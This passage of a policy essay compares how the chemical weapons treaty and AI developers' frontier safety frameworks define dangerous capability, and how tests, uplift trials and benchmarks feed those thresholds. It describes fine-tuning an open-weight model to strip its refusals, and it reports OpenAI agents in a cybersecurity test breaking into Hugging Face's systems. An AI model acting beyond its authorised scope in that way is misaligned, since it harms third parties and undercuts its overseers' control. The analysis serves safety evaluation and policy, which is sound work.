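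Kelle concluded that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete". He wanted states to reaffirm the general purpose criterion and make clear that it applies beyond wars between states. Costanzi and Koblentz, writing before the attack on Navalny, wanted states to add more families to the schedules. States should do both, because inspectors can't work out from a general criterion which laboratories to visit, and even a longer list will miss something. They had an opportunity at the treaty's review conference in May 2023, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

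### Does practice lean towards the list?

Governments still cite the general rule, so the chemical treaty doesn't show the first sign of drift. It is less clear that the OPCW could detect an unlisted chemical as easily as a listed one. In 2003 an OPCW report recorded its scientific advisory board's advice to add certain unlisted chemicals to the database that inspectors use to identify samples. Twenty years later, in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023), the board was still asking for more data on unlisted chemicals. It also recommended finding out whether portable equipment could detect them and working with outside laboratories that had experience with them.

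In the same report, the board found that even listed chemicals could be poorly understood. More than two years after the Novichok amendment took effect, it still saw significant gaps in the OPCW's knowledge of the new entries, including how to treat victims and whether protective equipment worked. The board urged governments to share what they knew. Some of them presumably had the same worries about secrecy that had originally kept the agents off the list.

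Officials who are not chemists have another reason to prefer a list. Kelle explained that they may find it hard to tell whether a molecule belongs to a scheduled family, and that the general rule also requires them to judge what somebody intends to do with it. Laboratories generally need a reference sample or data to identify a chemical, and these exist only for chemicals that someone has already studied, so none of this is strong evidence of drift. This also means the ban covers far more than the OPCW can readily check.

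There is also evidence that states apply the chemical weapons treaty beyond its lists. In December 2021 the member states decided that law enforcement does not justify spraying people with drugs that act on the central nervous system, as Russian forces did in the Moscow theatre in 2002. The decision clarified one of the treaty's permitted purposes and, as the advisory board noted, added nothing to the schedules. If states applied the treaty only to listed chemicals, they would have argued about which drugs to list.

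A recent dispute was partly about which of the two treaties covers toxins. *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin* (Lawless, February 2026) reported that Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands had found epibatidine, a frog toxin not listed in the chemical treaty's schedules, in samples from the body of Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier. Russia denied poisoning him. According to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026), its representative also argued that such toxins "cannot be a subject of discussion within the OPCW" because they come under the biological treaty.

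That argument is weak because the chemical treaty covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin", and its Schedule 1 includes two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. A toxin can fall under both treaties. In March 2026 the Czech Republic (2026) called the poisoning a grave breach of the chemical treaty and supported a formal request for clarification.

Which treaty applies matters because the biological one has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it but kept running a large biological weapons programme, and anthrax leaked from one of the programme's plants in 1979. The treaty's broad general rule still applied, but other governments had no routine way to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying it.

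### What carries over to AI

The OPCW's scientific advisers expect AI to make the limits of the schedules more obvious. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by one of their working groups, cites a study in which researchers used a commercial drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. Many of them may be less dangerous than the predictions suggest. But states took 27 months to add four entries to the schedules, so they could not keep up by listing such molecules one at a time.

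AI developers and legislators could separate the rule from the list in the same way. They could define a dangerous model by the serious harm it would help people do, name biology and cyberattacks as areas that companies must always test, and state that the list is not the definition. If a model proved dangerous in some other way, its developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the danger wasn't listed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also selects risks in two parts.

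The general purpose criterion is much harder to copy in AI regulation. A factory's stock of a chemical has an owner and usually only a few uses. A general-purpose model may have millions of users, most of whom want help with emails or code, while a few may want help with a weapon. If a regulator applied the criterion to the developer's purpose, nearly every commercial model would pass. Applying it to each user's purpose would separate acceptable users from dangerous ones but wouldn't determine whether the model needs safeguards.

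The quantity criterion doesn't help much with AI either. A tonne of nerve agent is suspicious because protective research needs far less, but you can tell little about what anyone wants a model for from the number of copies. The criterion of type is more promising, at least for specialised systems. If someone trained a model only to design toxins, a regulator could reasonably demand a justification, as inspectors would for a Schedule 1 chemical.

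The OPCW advisers suggested considering a user's purpose when they ask for access. Companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis could check a user's identity, employer and stated purpose before providing advanced functions. Governments could also look for warning signs, such as repeated high-risk requests or attempts to hide who is making them. The advisers thought this would become more important as laboratories move online, because monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may then give only a partial picture. These checks are closer to the general purpose criterion than a capability threshold is, since they concern what a particular person wants to do. However, users can lie, and a company can't check people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

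Developers therefore have to rely much more on capability than the chemical treaty does. The treaty's drafters could use a capacity test broad enough to include caffeine because the purpose test excludes ordinary uses. A capability threshold for a general-purpose model has no purpose test to narrow it, so its wording has to separate dangerous models from ones that are only useful.

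## How AI developers word and revise their capability thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a capability threshold for models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The texts in force in late 2026 are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would revise its framework, but it was still applying Version 2 two weeks later.

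### One threshold in five parts

A threshold of this kind has to specify who gets help from the model, what to compare their results with, what they are trying to do, how much the model helps, and what harm could follow.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High" level) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | People or groups with low to medium resources |
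| Compared with what | Not stated | The tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Doing what | Making or obtaining chemical or biological weapons, and deploying them | Creating known biological or chemical threats | "Reference scenarios" for CBRN attacks |
| How much help | "Significantly" | "Meaningful" | Enough to add to expected harm |
| What harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Harm at "severe scale" |

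Anthropic and OpenAI describe the skill of the person being helped, while Google DeepMind describes the person's resources. If a model gives advice that only an experienced virologist could follow, it doesn't cross Anthropic's or OpenAI's threshold, however much it helps the virologist, but it might cross Google DeepMind's, because a virologist working alone may have very little money or equipment.

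OpenAI and Google DeepMind use a fixed baseline, which stops risk from building up unnoticed. Suppose a novice with the tools of 2021 has a 1 per cent chance of making a certain pathogen, and each of five successive models adds two percentage points. Each model looks only slightly more dangerous than the one before, but the fifth raises the chance to 11 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in 2021. However, testers will find it harder each year to recreate the conditions of 2021, as people get used to working with AI and AI-written text fills more of the web. All three companies can also consider what rivals' models already do when they choose safeguards, which partly undoes the benefit of a fixed baseline.

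The task a threshold names matters because making a weapon and using it effectively are different problems. Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, but its members released it on the Tokyo subway by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas. A model that could help a novice make the gas, but not spread it any more effectively than that, would meet OpenAI's threshold and perhaps not Anthropic's, which also mentions deployment. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't describe its reference scenarios, so outsiders can't tell whether such a model would meet its threshold.

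None of the companies puts a number on the amount of help, so in Kaplow's terms these thresholds are still standards. Only OpenAI gives figures for the harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, and chooses not to adopt a legal definition.

### Help for experts and well-funded teams

Anthropic's higher threshold, for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, is the most precisely worded of the group. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes explain that the team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, that there might be hundreds of such specialists, and that "otherwise" could mean having only the best AI models of 2023. The team must be able to take a weapon from design to release.

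Anthropic's benchmark for harm is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Franklin Lindsay used the same method in the 1940s when he compared weapons with plagues and earthquakes. COVID-19 is a much narrower benchmark than his, though figures for its death toll range from about 7 million reported deaths to estimates of 15 million or more.

This wording is recent. Anthropic's published list of changes (2026) shows that it added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop CBRN weapons. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". It is hard to say whether the current text is stricter than the 2025 text. A small team is weaker than a state programme, so a model must do more to make the team dangerous, but the new text also specifies what kind of help counts.

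OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", covers a model that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also covers a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention, regardless of the user's skill.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a lower level in April 2026 for models that create a material risk of CBRN attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe".

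### Thresholds with numbers in them

The companies have been more willing to use numbers for AI research. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research.

Doubling the speed of progress squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Fitting two such years into one would produce a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If that pace lasted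 a full year from Anthropic's starting point, the gain would be 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000 times. A superhuman AI researcher would also meet OpenAI's Critical level, whatever the pace of progress.

Anthropic's threshold includes numbers, but the company has still had to reword it twice since its February 2026 rewrite. The July revision addressed a case in which progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. AI would then have doubled the pace of progress without any visible acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

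A company can set a numerical threshold here because it can observe its own research speeding up. Google DeepMind plans to use information about its own progress in the same way. Nobody can observe how many more biological attacks a model would cause without letting the attacks happen, so companies have to judge that risk from tests on substitute tasks.

### How a domain gets onto the list

Each of these thresholds is a capacity test, but a company applies the test only in domains it has already listed. The frameworks therefore combine a definition by capacity with a definition by list. OpenAI lists biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind lists CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research together with misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological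 weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks.

OpenAI is unusually open about how a domain qualifies. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and required safeguards, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
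- Severe: the harm could reach the level of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could achieve the same result, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it.

Suppose a model could show someone with a hired digger how to make a large dam fail. The path to harm is clear, thousands of people could die within hours, and few people without engineering training could have worked out the method in 2021. The danger then gets onto the list only if somebody can build a good test for it. Unlike the other four criteria, which concern the harm, this one depends on the skill of the testers, so a very serious danger can fail it because it is badly understood.

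OpenAI has a second tier, called "Research Categories," for areas where it promises to develop threat models and tests but has no formal thresholds. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there in 2025. OpenAI explained that much of the relevant expertise is classified, that builders would also need fissile material and special equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse requests for help with such weapons.

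The last criterion excludes most harm that builds up slowly. President Trump's case for calling fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction relied on overdose deaths spread over many years, and an AI risk of that kind would be unlikely to qualify unless society had no way to respond. This limit is reasonable for a policy about emergencies, but it means the list can leave out a harm that kills far more people than the severity figure requires.

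### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and autonomy. It allowed OpenAI to release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached medium for persuasion when the company removed the category in April 2025. If a model had scored one level higher under the old rules, OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before releasing it.

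OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The company would rely instead on its ban on using its products for political campaigning and on its investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe quoted by Fortune (2025), saw a shift away from treating persuasion as a core risk.

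OpenAI didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Measurability is unlikely, since the company had been scoring its models on persuasion for over a year. The last criterion is more likely, because propaganda usually works slowly and people can answer it. But OpenAI introduced the criteria and removed persuasion in the same document, so it is hard to know whether it used the criteria to make the decision or only to justify one it had already made. Its treatment of nuclear weapons is some evidence that it applied the criteria in earnest, because nobody doubts that a nuclear attack would be severe.

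Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own list. Google DeepMind (2025) said the threshold builds on its research into how generative AI can manipulate people. A model crosses the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. The company still calls the threshold exploratory.

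The two companies seem to mostly agree about the facts. Google DeepMind also expects harm from manipulation to arrive slowly and thinks society has workable defences. It used those points to argue against expensive security for models capable of manipulation, while OpenAI took the subject off its list for similar reasons.

Manipulation has since returned to one of OpenAI's documents, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. The framework names harmful manipulation as a risk category alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. It has a table of risk tiers for each of the other three categories but not for manipulation, because OpenAI considers monitoring after release more useful than testing beforehand.

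### The lists from 2023 to 2026

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has entries for the first two versions of Google DeepMind's framework, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) and *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). The later one includes the term "deceptive alignment", which means that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

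| Date | Version | What the company listed or changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | General test for catastrophic misuse, with biological weapons as the first area to study; also autonomy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomy; a continuing search for unknown categories |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
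| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Specific thresholds for CBRN and AI research replace the general test; self-replication becomes a checkpoint for further study |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Biosecurity widened to CBRN; autonomy dropped; deceptive alignment added |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | CBRN threshold for state programmes added; AI research split into two levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Persuasion dropped; nuclear, radiological and most of autonomy moved to Research Categories; periodic review of the list |
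| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Harmful manipulation added |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | CBRN narrowed to chemical and biological; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings added |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Misalignment merged with AI research; lower levels added; continuing assessment of other domains |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Threshold for novel weapons reworded |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | AI research threshold reworded; the listed threats are a minimum for risk reports |

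None of the current frameworks has a true open clause like the one in the 1948 definition, which on paper covered any future weapon of comparable effect as soon as somebody developed it. Google DeepMind promises to keep assessing other domains, and OpenAI promises to review its categories, but a model with an unlisted danger crosses no threshold until the company amends its list. Amending the list is like adding a chemical to the schedules of the chemical weapons treaty, except that the treaty also has a general prohibition that covers the chemical before it is listed.

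Anthropic comes closest to having an open clause. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The report must cover the listed threats "at a minimum" and explain how the company decides which catastrophic risks to assess. An outside reader could therefore ask why the report left out the dam, though Anthropic would not have to do anything about it.

Anthropic also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other companies don't. It argued that if only the careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. A developer can therefore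 reduce the duties attached to a threshold without narrowing the threshold's definition.

### Are the lists drifting?

Companies still use the general wording within a listed domain. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) repeats the threshold's two conditions and explains the evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the problems before. It built a newer set of problems and had experts examine what Astra could do against a well-protected browser and operating system, rather than letting the benchmark score decide whether Astra met the threshold.

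The way companies choose the domains provides more evidence of drift. Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a dangerous model partly by whether access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with resources such as search engines. That test would have covered a model that could cripple a country's power grid. Anthropic replaced that test in October 2024 to match safeguards to specific capabilities, and its current policy has no misuse threshold that such a model would cross. The company can still restrict the model under its other policies, but it dropped the general wording from this one even though the policy's purpose is still to prevent catastrophes.

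Developers also use proxies within the domains. OpenAI uses its biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons too, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Anthropic's research threshold covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it says is "more tractable to assess" and could speed up all the others. Both shortcuts are sensible filters, but they could fail if a model became very good at chemistry or weapons design while remaining mediocre at the subject of the tests.

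The lists have changed far more than the one from 1948. In three years the companies added manipulation and misalignment, dropped persuasion, and both added and removed nuclear weapons, so a danger left off a list can clearly be added later. But few of these changes seem to have come from new measurements of harm. OpenAI dropped persuasion after its models' scores had risen, and stopped tracking nuclear weapons largely because it couldn't study them properly.

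An incident in July 2026 showed a gap in OpenAI's list of tracked capabilities. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI already tracked hacking skill and required some protection against misaligned models that had it. But it listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards only as Research Categories, with no thresholds of their own. After the break-in, the company announced that it would extend its approach beyond the current framework.

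### Agreement about severity, or about what is easy to test?

METR's 2025 comparison covered twelve companies, including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. Their most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and the Frontier Model Forum's example of a threshold also involved pathogens. These areas are probably dangerous, since so many developers in different countries worry about them. METR found that all twelve companies had a policy for updating their frameworks, and eight set conditions for halting development.

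Their judgements are not independent, though, so twelve similar lists are much weaker evidence than twelve separate investigations would be. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework helped inform its five criteria and that its own capability reports parallel Anthropic's. Google DeepMind cites METR, the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI and Anthropic. As GovAI observed, the frameworks have also formed a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and companies now write frameworks to comply with those laws.

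Some of the similarity comes from the old category of weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind's first framework covered only biosecurity, and the second widened this to CBRN, two months before OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons off its main list. OpenAI's 2026 compliance document has a section on CBRN, but the capabilities in its upper two tiers are all biological or chemical, so nuclear weapons are included in name but have no threshold. The old category can't explain why developers also cover cyberattacks and automated AI research, which were never part of the 1948 definition.

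Severity is a good reason to list biological weapons, given estimates that an anthrax attack could kill as many people as a hydrogen bomb. But it doesn't explain why two leading companies have no threshold for nuclear weapons, which would be near the top of any list ordered by severity alone. Measurability explains that better, and two companies say it affects their choices. Companies probably considered these subjects because of their severity, then chose which ones received thresholds largely based on the tests available. If so, the lists of thresholds should grow as testing improves, and a domain that remains unlisted long after a good test for it exists would be a stronger sign of drift than anything in the table.

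### Setting a limit on risk instead

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, considered the more direct approach of stating how much risk is too much. A company might promise, for example, that its model will not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing more than a given sum by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries set limits of this kind. American regulators expect failures that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

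A limit like this is closer to what people care about, since a capable model behind strong safeguards may cause little harm. It would also let companies compare different dangers. Suppose *N* people a year try to carry out a biological attack, a model raises each person's chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and a successful attack kills *D* people. If the model doesn't change how many people try or how deadly the attacks are, it adds *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D* expected deaths a year. A company could calculate the same figure for cyberattacks or dam failures and add the results together.

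Nobody knows the inputs to this estimate. If between 2 and 200 people attempt an attack each year, the model raises each one's chance of success by 0.1 to 5 percentage points, and a successful attack kills between 1,000 and 100,000 people, the expected toll is anywhere from 2 to 1 million extra deaths a year. Aircraft engineers can test parts and study decades of flights, but AI developers have no record of comparable attacks to learn from. The paper therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, but for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

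Companies have taken small steps in this direction. Google DeepMind's wording about "additional expected harm" sets a risk threshold without a figure, and Anthropic's reports must assess overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Neither company has published a maximum probability. A company that did would have to say how many expected deaths it was willing to accept, and Koessler and her colleagues thought regulators were ultimately better placed to make that choice. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticised the company for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. A numerical limit alone wouldn't fix that, because a company could choose assumptions that put the model in the example above on either side of a limit of 100 expected deaths a year.

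A limit on total risk would in principle cover the dam as well as the pathogen, without a list of domains. In practice, analysts would still need a list, because they can only add up the risks of scenarios that somebody has thought of and tried to estimate.

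## Testing what a model could be adapted to do

ATF measured "readily" by timing how long someone who had never encountered a gun kit took to assemble one. AI developers can test adaptability in a similar way. American AI policy has used the phrase "could be easily modified". Like "readily", this phrase can only be tested once someone has set limits on the modification.

Suppose a company worries that its model could show someone with a hired digger how to make a dam fail. Its testers would first write a scenario that specifies what the attacker already knows and what would count as success. Since they can't test an attack on a real dam, they would use a substitute task, such as finding the weak points in drawings of an imaginary one. They would switch off the model's safeguards, because refusals could hide what the model is able to do. Then they would add whatever a serious attacker might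 add, such as engineering software, web search, repeated attempts or further training. They would compare the results with those of people who have the same drawings but no model. Finally, someone would have to judge whether the difference is big enough to matter.

Most mistakes in this process make a model look safer than it is, since testers can easily overlook a tool or give up too early. But a weak comparison group makes a model look more dangerous than it is. If the people without the model can't use a search engine, almost any model will seem to help a lot.

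### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Someone with a copy can run the model without OpenAI monitoring it and train it further, so testing only the released version would miss much of the risk. OpenAI accepted in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". This is a capacity test that includes adaptation, limited by the words "reasonable" and "feasibly".

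Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made those limits more specific. They imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing harmful requests and to do as well as possible in biology and hacking.

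One of their tests used long-form questions about biological threats, on which human experts score about 20 per cent. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it scored higher than the experts. Part of that ability must have been present before the extra training, but a tester who looked only at the released version would have recorded none of it.

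The extra training helped less in other areas. The model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had written training data for that task. It scored below o3, an older closed OpenAI model, on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. The two models scored about the same on outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. Every model the team tested in simulated computer networks failed completely unless it received hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, and the company released it.

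This was a serious attempt, because OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match. But OpenAI also wanted to release the model it was testing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might have got further. They also warned against relying only on comparisons with models that are already public, because without a fixed baseline these can hide a gradual build-up of risk.

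### Trials with novices and experts

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower biology thresholds refer to people with only basic training, so the most direct test is to give such people a model and see what they can do with it. A benchmark score doesn't measure whether a person could put the model's advice into practice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this kind in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet. Over eight weeks the laboratory ran 39 four-hour sessions, in which the novices attempted five tasks that together resemble a workflow from virus research. The researchers registered their design publicly before the participants began. One of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum, represents AI companies, but funders had no authority over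 the design.

About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the workflow, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Because so few people finished, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the whole workflow.

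Novices gained far more from AI models on tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience did longer coding tasks. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did even better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce.

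The two results are compatible because a chatbot can answer a written question, but a novice in a laboratory also needs manual skill and has to notice when something has gone wrong. The finding about models working alone also suggests that uplift trials partly measure how well the participants use AI. Ordinary users will probably get better at that, so an old trial may understate how much the same model could help a novice today.

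Anthropic's tests for its higher biology threshold involve experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Teams used the model to write research plans in two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small changes to existing work.

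Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that the company hadn't explained what score would have changed its mind. The criticism is fair, because without such a score the company can call every new result modest.

### Why a failed test shows less than a passed one

Passing a fair test shows that at least one way of using the model works, but failing shows only that testers didn't find one with the tools, time and money they had.

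A model that can do a task may still fail a test of it by chance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A tester who had run it only once would probably have seen it fail. Even ten straight failures would not prove a model incapable, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail ten times in a row about once in 18 tries.

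More attempts don't help if they all share the same flaw, such as a badly designed tool or an early version of the model. A newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI received completed both of the institute's ranges, including one that no model had finished before.

Wallace and colleagues put more trust in failures, arguing that a poor score on their hacking tests was a "strong indicator" that a model lacked skills it would need for a real attack. Their argument is sound when the test is easier than a real attack, because a model that can't do the easier task won't manage the harder one. Their model also failed in ways that would spoil a real attack, such as mismanaging its time and abandoning promising approaches.

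But a conclusion like that can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, as it can for a gun kit. People who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 still have it, and they can try again with newer tools or with a stronger model directing it.

A pass can also be misleading, because the model may have seen the answers in training or looked them up during the test. To prevent lookups, OpenAI blocked websites containing solutions to its hacking puzzles. A suspect pass is usually easier to investigate than a failure, because testers can read what the model did and check whether it solved the task legitimately.

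### Measuring the effort

ATF's definition of "readily" includes time, expertise, equipment and expense. Testers can describe a model's adaptability in similar terms, by reporting the least effort anyone has needed to bring it to a dangerous level. If nobody has succeeded, they can report the greatest effort that failed. For gpt-oss in 2025, expert staff and a budget in the millions of dollars were not enough to reach High. Reporting this is more useful than calling the model safe, because readers can decide whether a richer attacker is likely.

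The number of attempts a model needs also matters. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each of their hardest hacking puzzles to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching through public code on a private computer could make that many attempts. On a company's live network, hundreds of failed attempts would be much more likely to attract attention.

Developers can make a model harder to adapt by changing how they build it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, and removed material about biological threats from some models' training text. These filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of 2,000 books. Protections that developers add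 after the main training failed after less than a tenth as much further training. The researchers saw no loss in the filtered models' unrelated abilities.

Despite the filtering, the models could still use dangerous information supplied alongside a question, for example through a search tool. Giving a filtered model the right documents is easy for anyone who has them and can recognise them, and it avoids the laborious work of retraining the model. Novices may not recognise the right documents, so the filtering probably hinders them more than it hinders experts.

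Milder filtering may do very little. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half and removed some hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model without that cut, and found no sign that the cut had weakened gpt-oss at biology. Filtering is likely to work better for biology than for hacking, because some dangerous biological knowledge is specialised enough to remove, while much of a model's hacking ability comes from ordinary programming data.

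### From a broad threshold to 52 questions

OpenAI judges whether a model has reached its High threshold for biology partly with tests much narrower than the threshold's wording. For one of them, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote up laboratory protocols from their own work that couldn't be found online. OpenAI kept 52 protocols, each with questions about what would happen if a step went wrong. Twelve biologists with PhDs answered one question per protocol, and OpenAI treats a score at their 80th percentile as an indicator that a model has reached the threshold.

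Judging whether a model could help someone carry out a mass killing therefore depends partly on whether the model can outscore roughly the third-best of 12 people on 52 written answers. The test's design is reasonable, because troubleshooting is a real obstacle for novices, unpublished protocols make cheating harder, and experts provide a sensible comparison. But a model could be poor at troubleshooting and still help an attacker in some other way.

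OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for the evaluations used to assess High and Critical biological capabilities, followed by "additional informational assessments". This shows readers which tests the assessment relies on, but it also creates a risk that staff will discount a worrying result because it came from an informational test. If they stop looking beyond the named evaluations, the threshold will in practice become a list of benchmarks, even though its wording stays the same.

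A fixed set of tests also becomes less useful over time. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The Decoder reported that, earlier in 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded what AISI's test suite could measure, which left very wide uncertainty about what they could do.

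Much harder tests have their own problem. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability, but the model would have fallen below that threshold if the company had defined it as solving an Elite challenge. The lower levels are also a poor guide to difficulty for a machine, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. A legislator who wrote any of these levels into law would be relying on human guesses about how hard a challenge is for a model.

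When a model reaches the top of a benchmark, testers whose threshold is broadly worded can use that wording to design a new test. OpenAI and AISI both did this in 2026. But designing a test takes time, and testers may not have much before models improve further.

### The Zero Energy network

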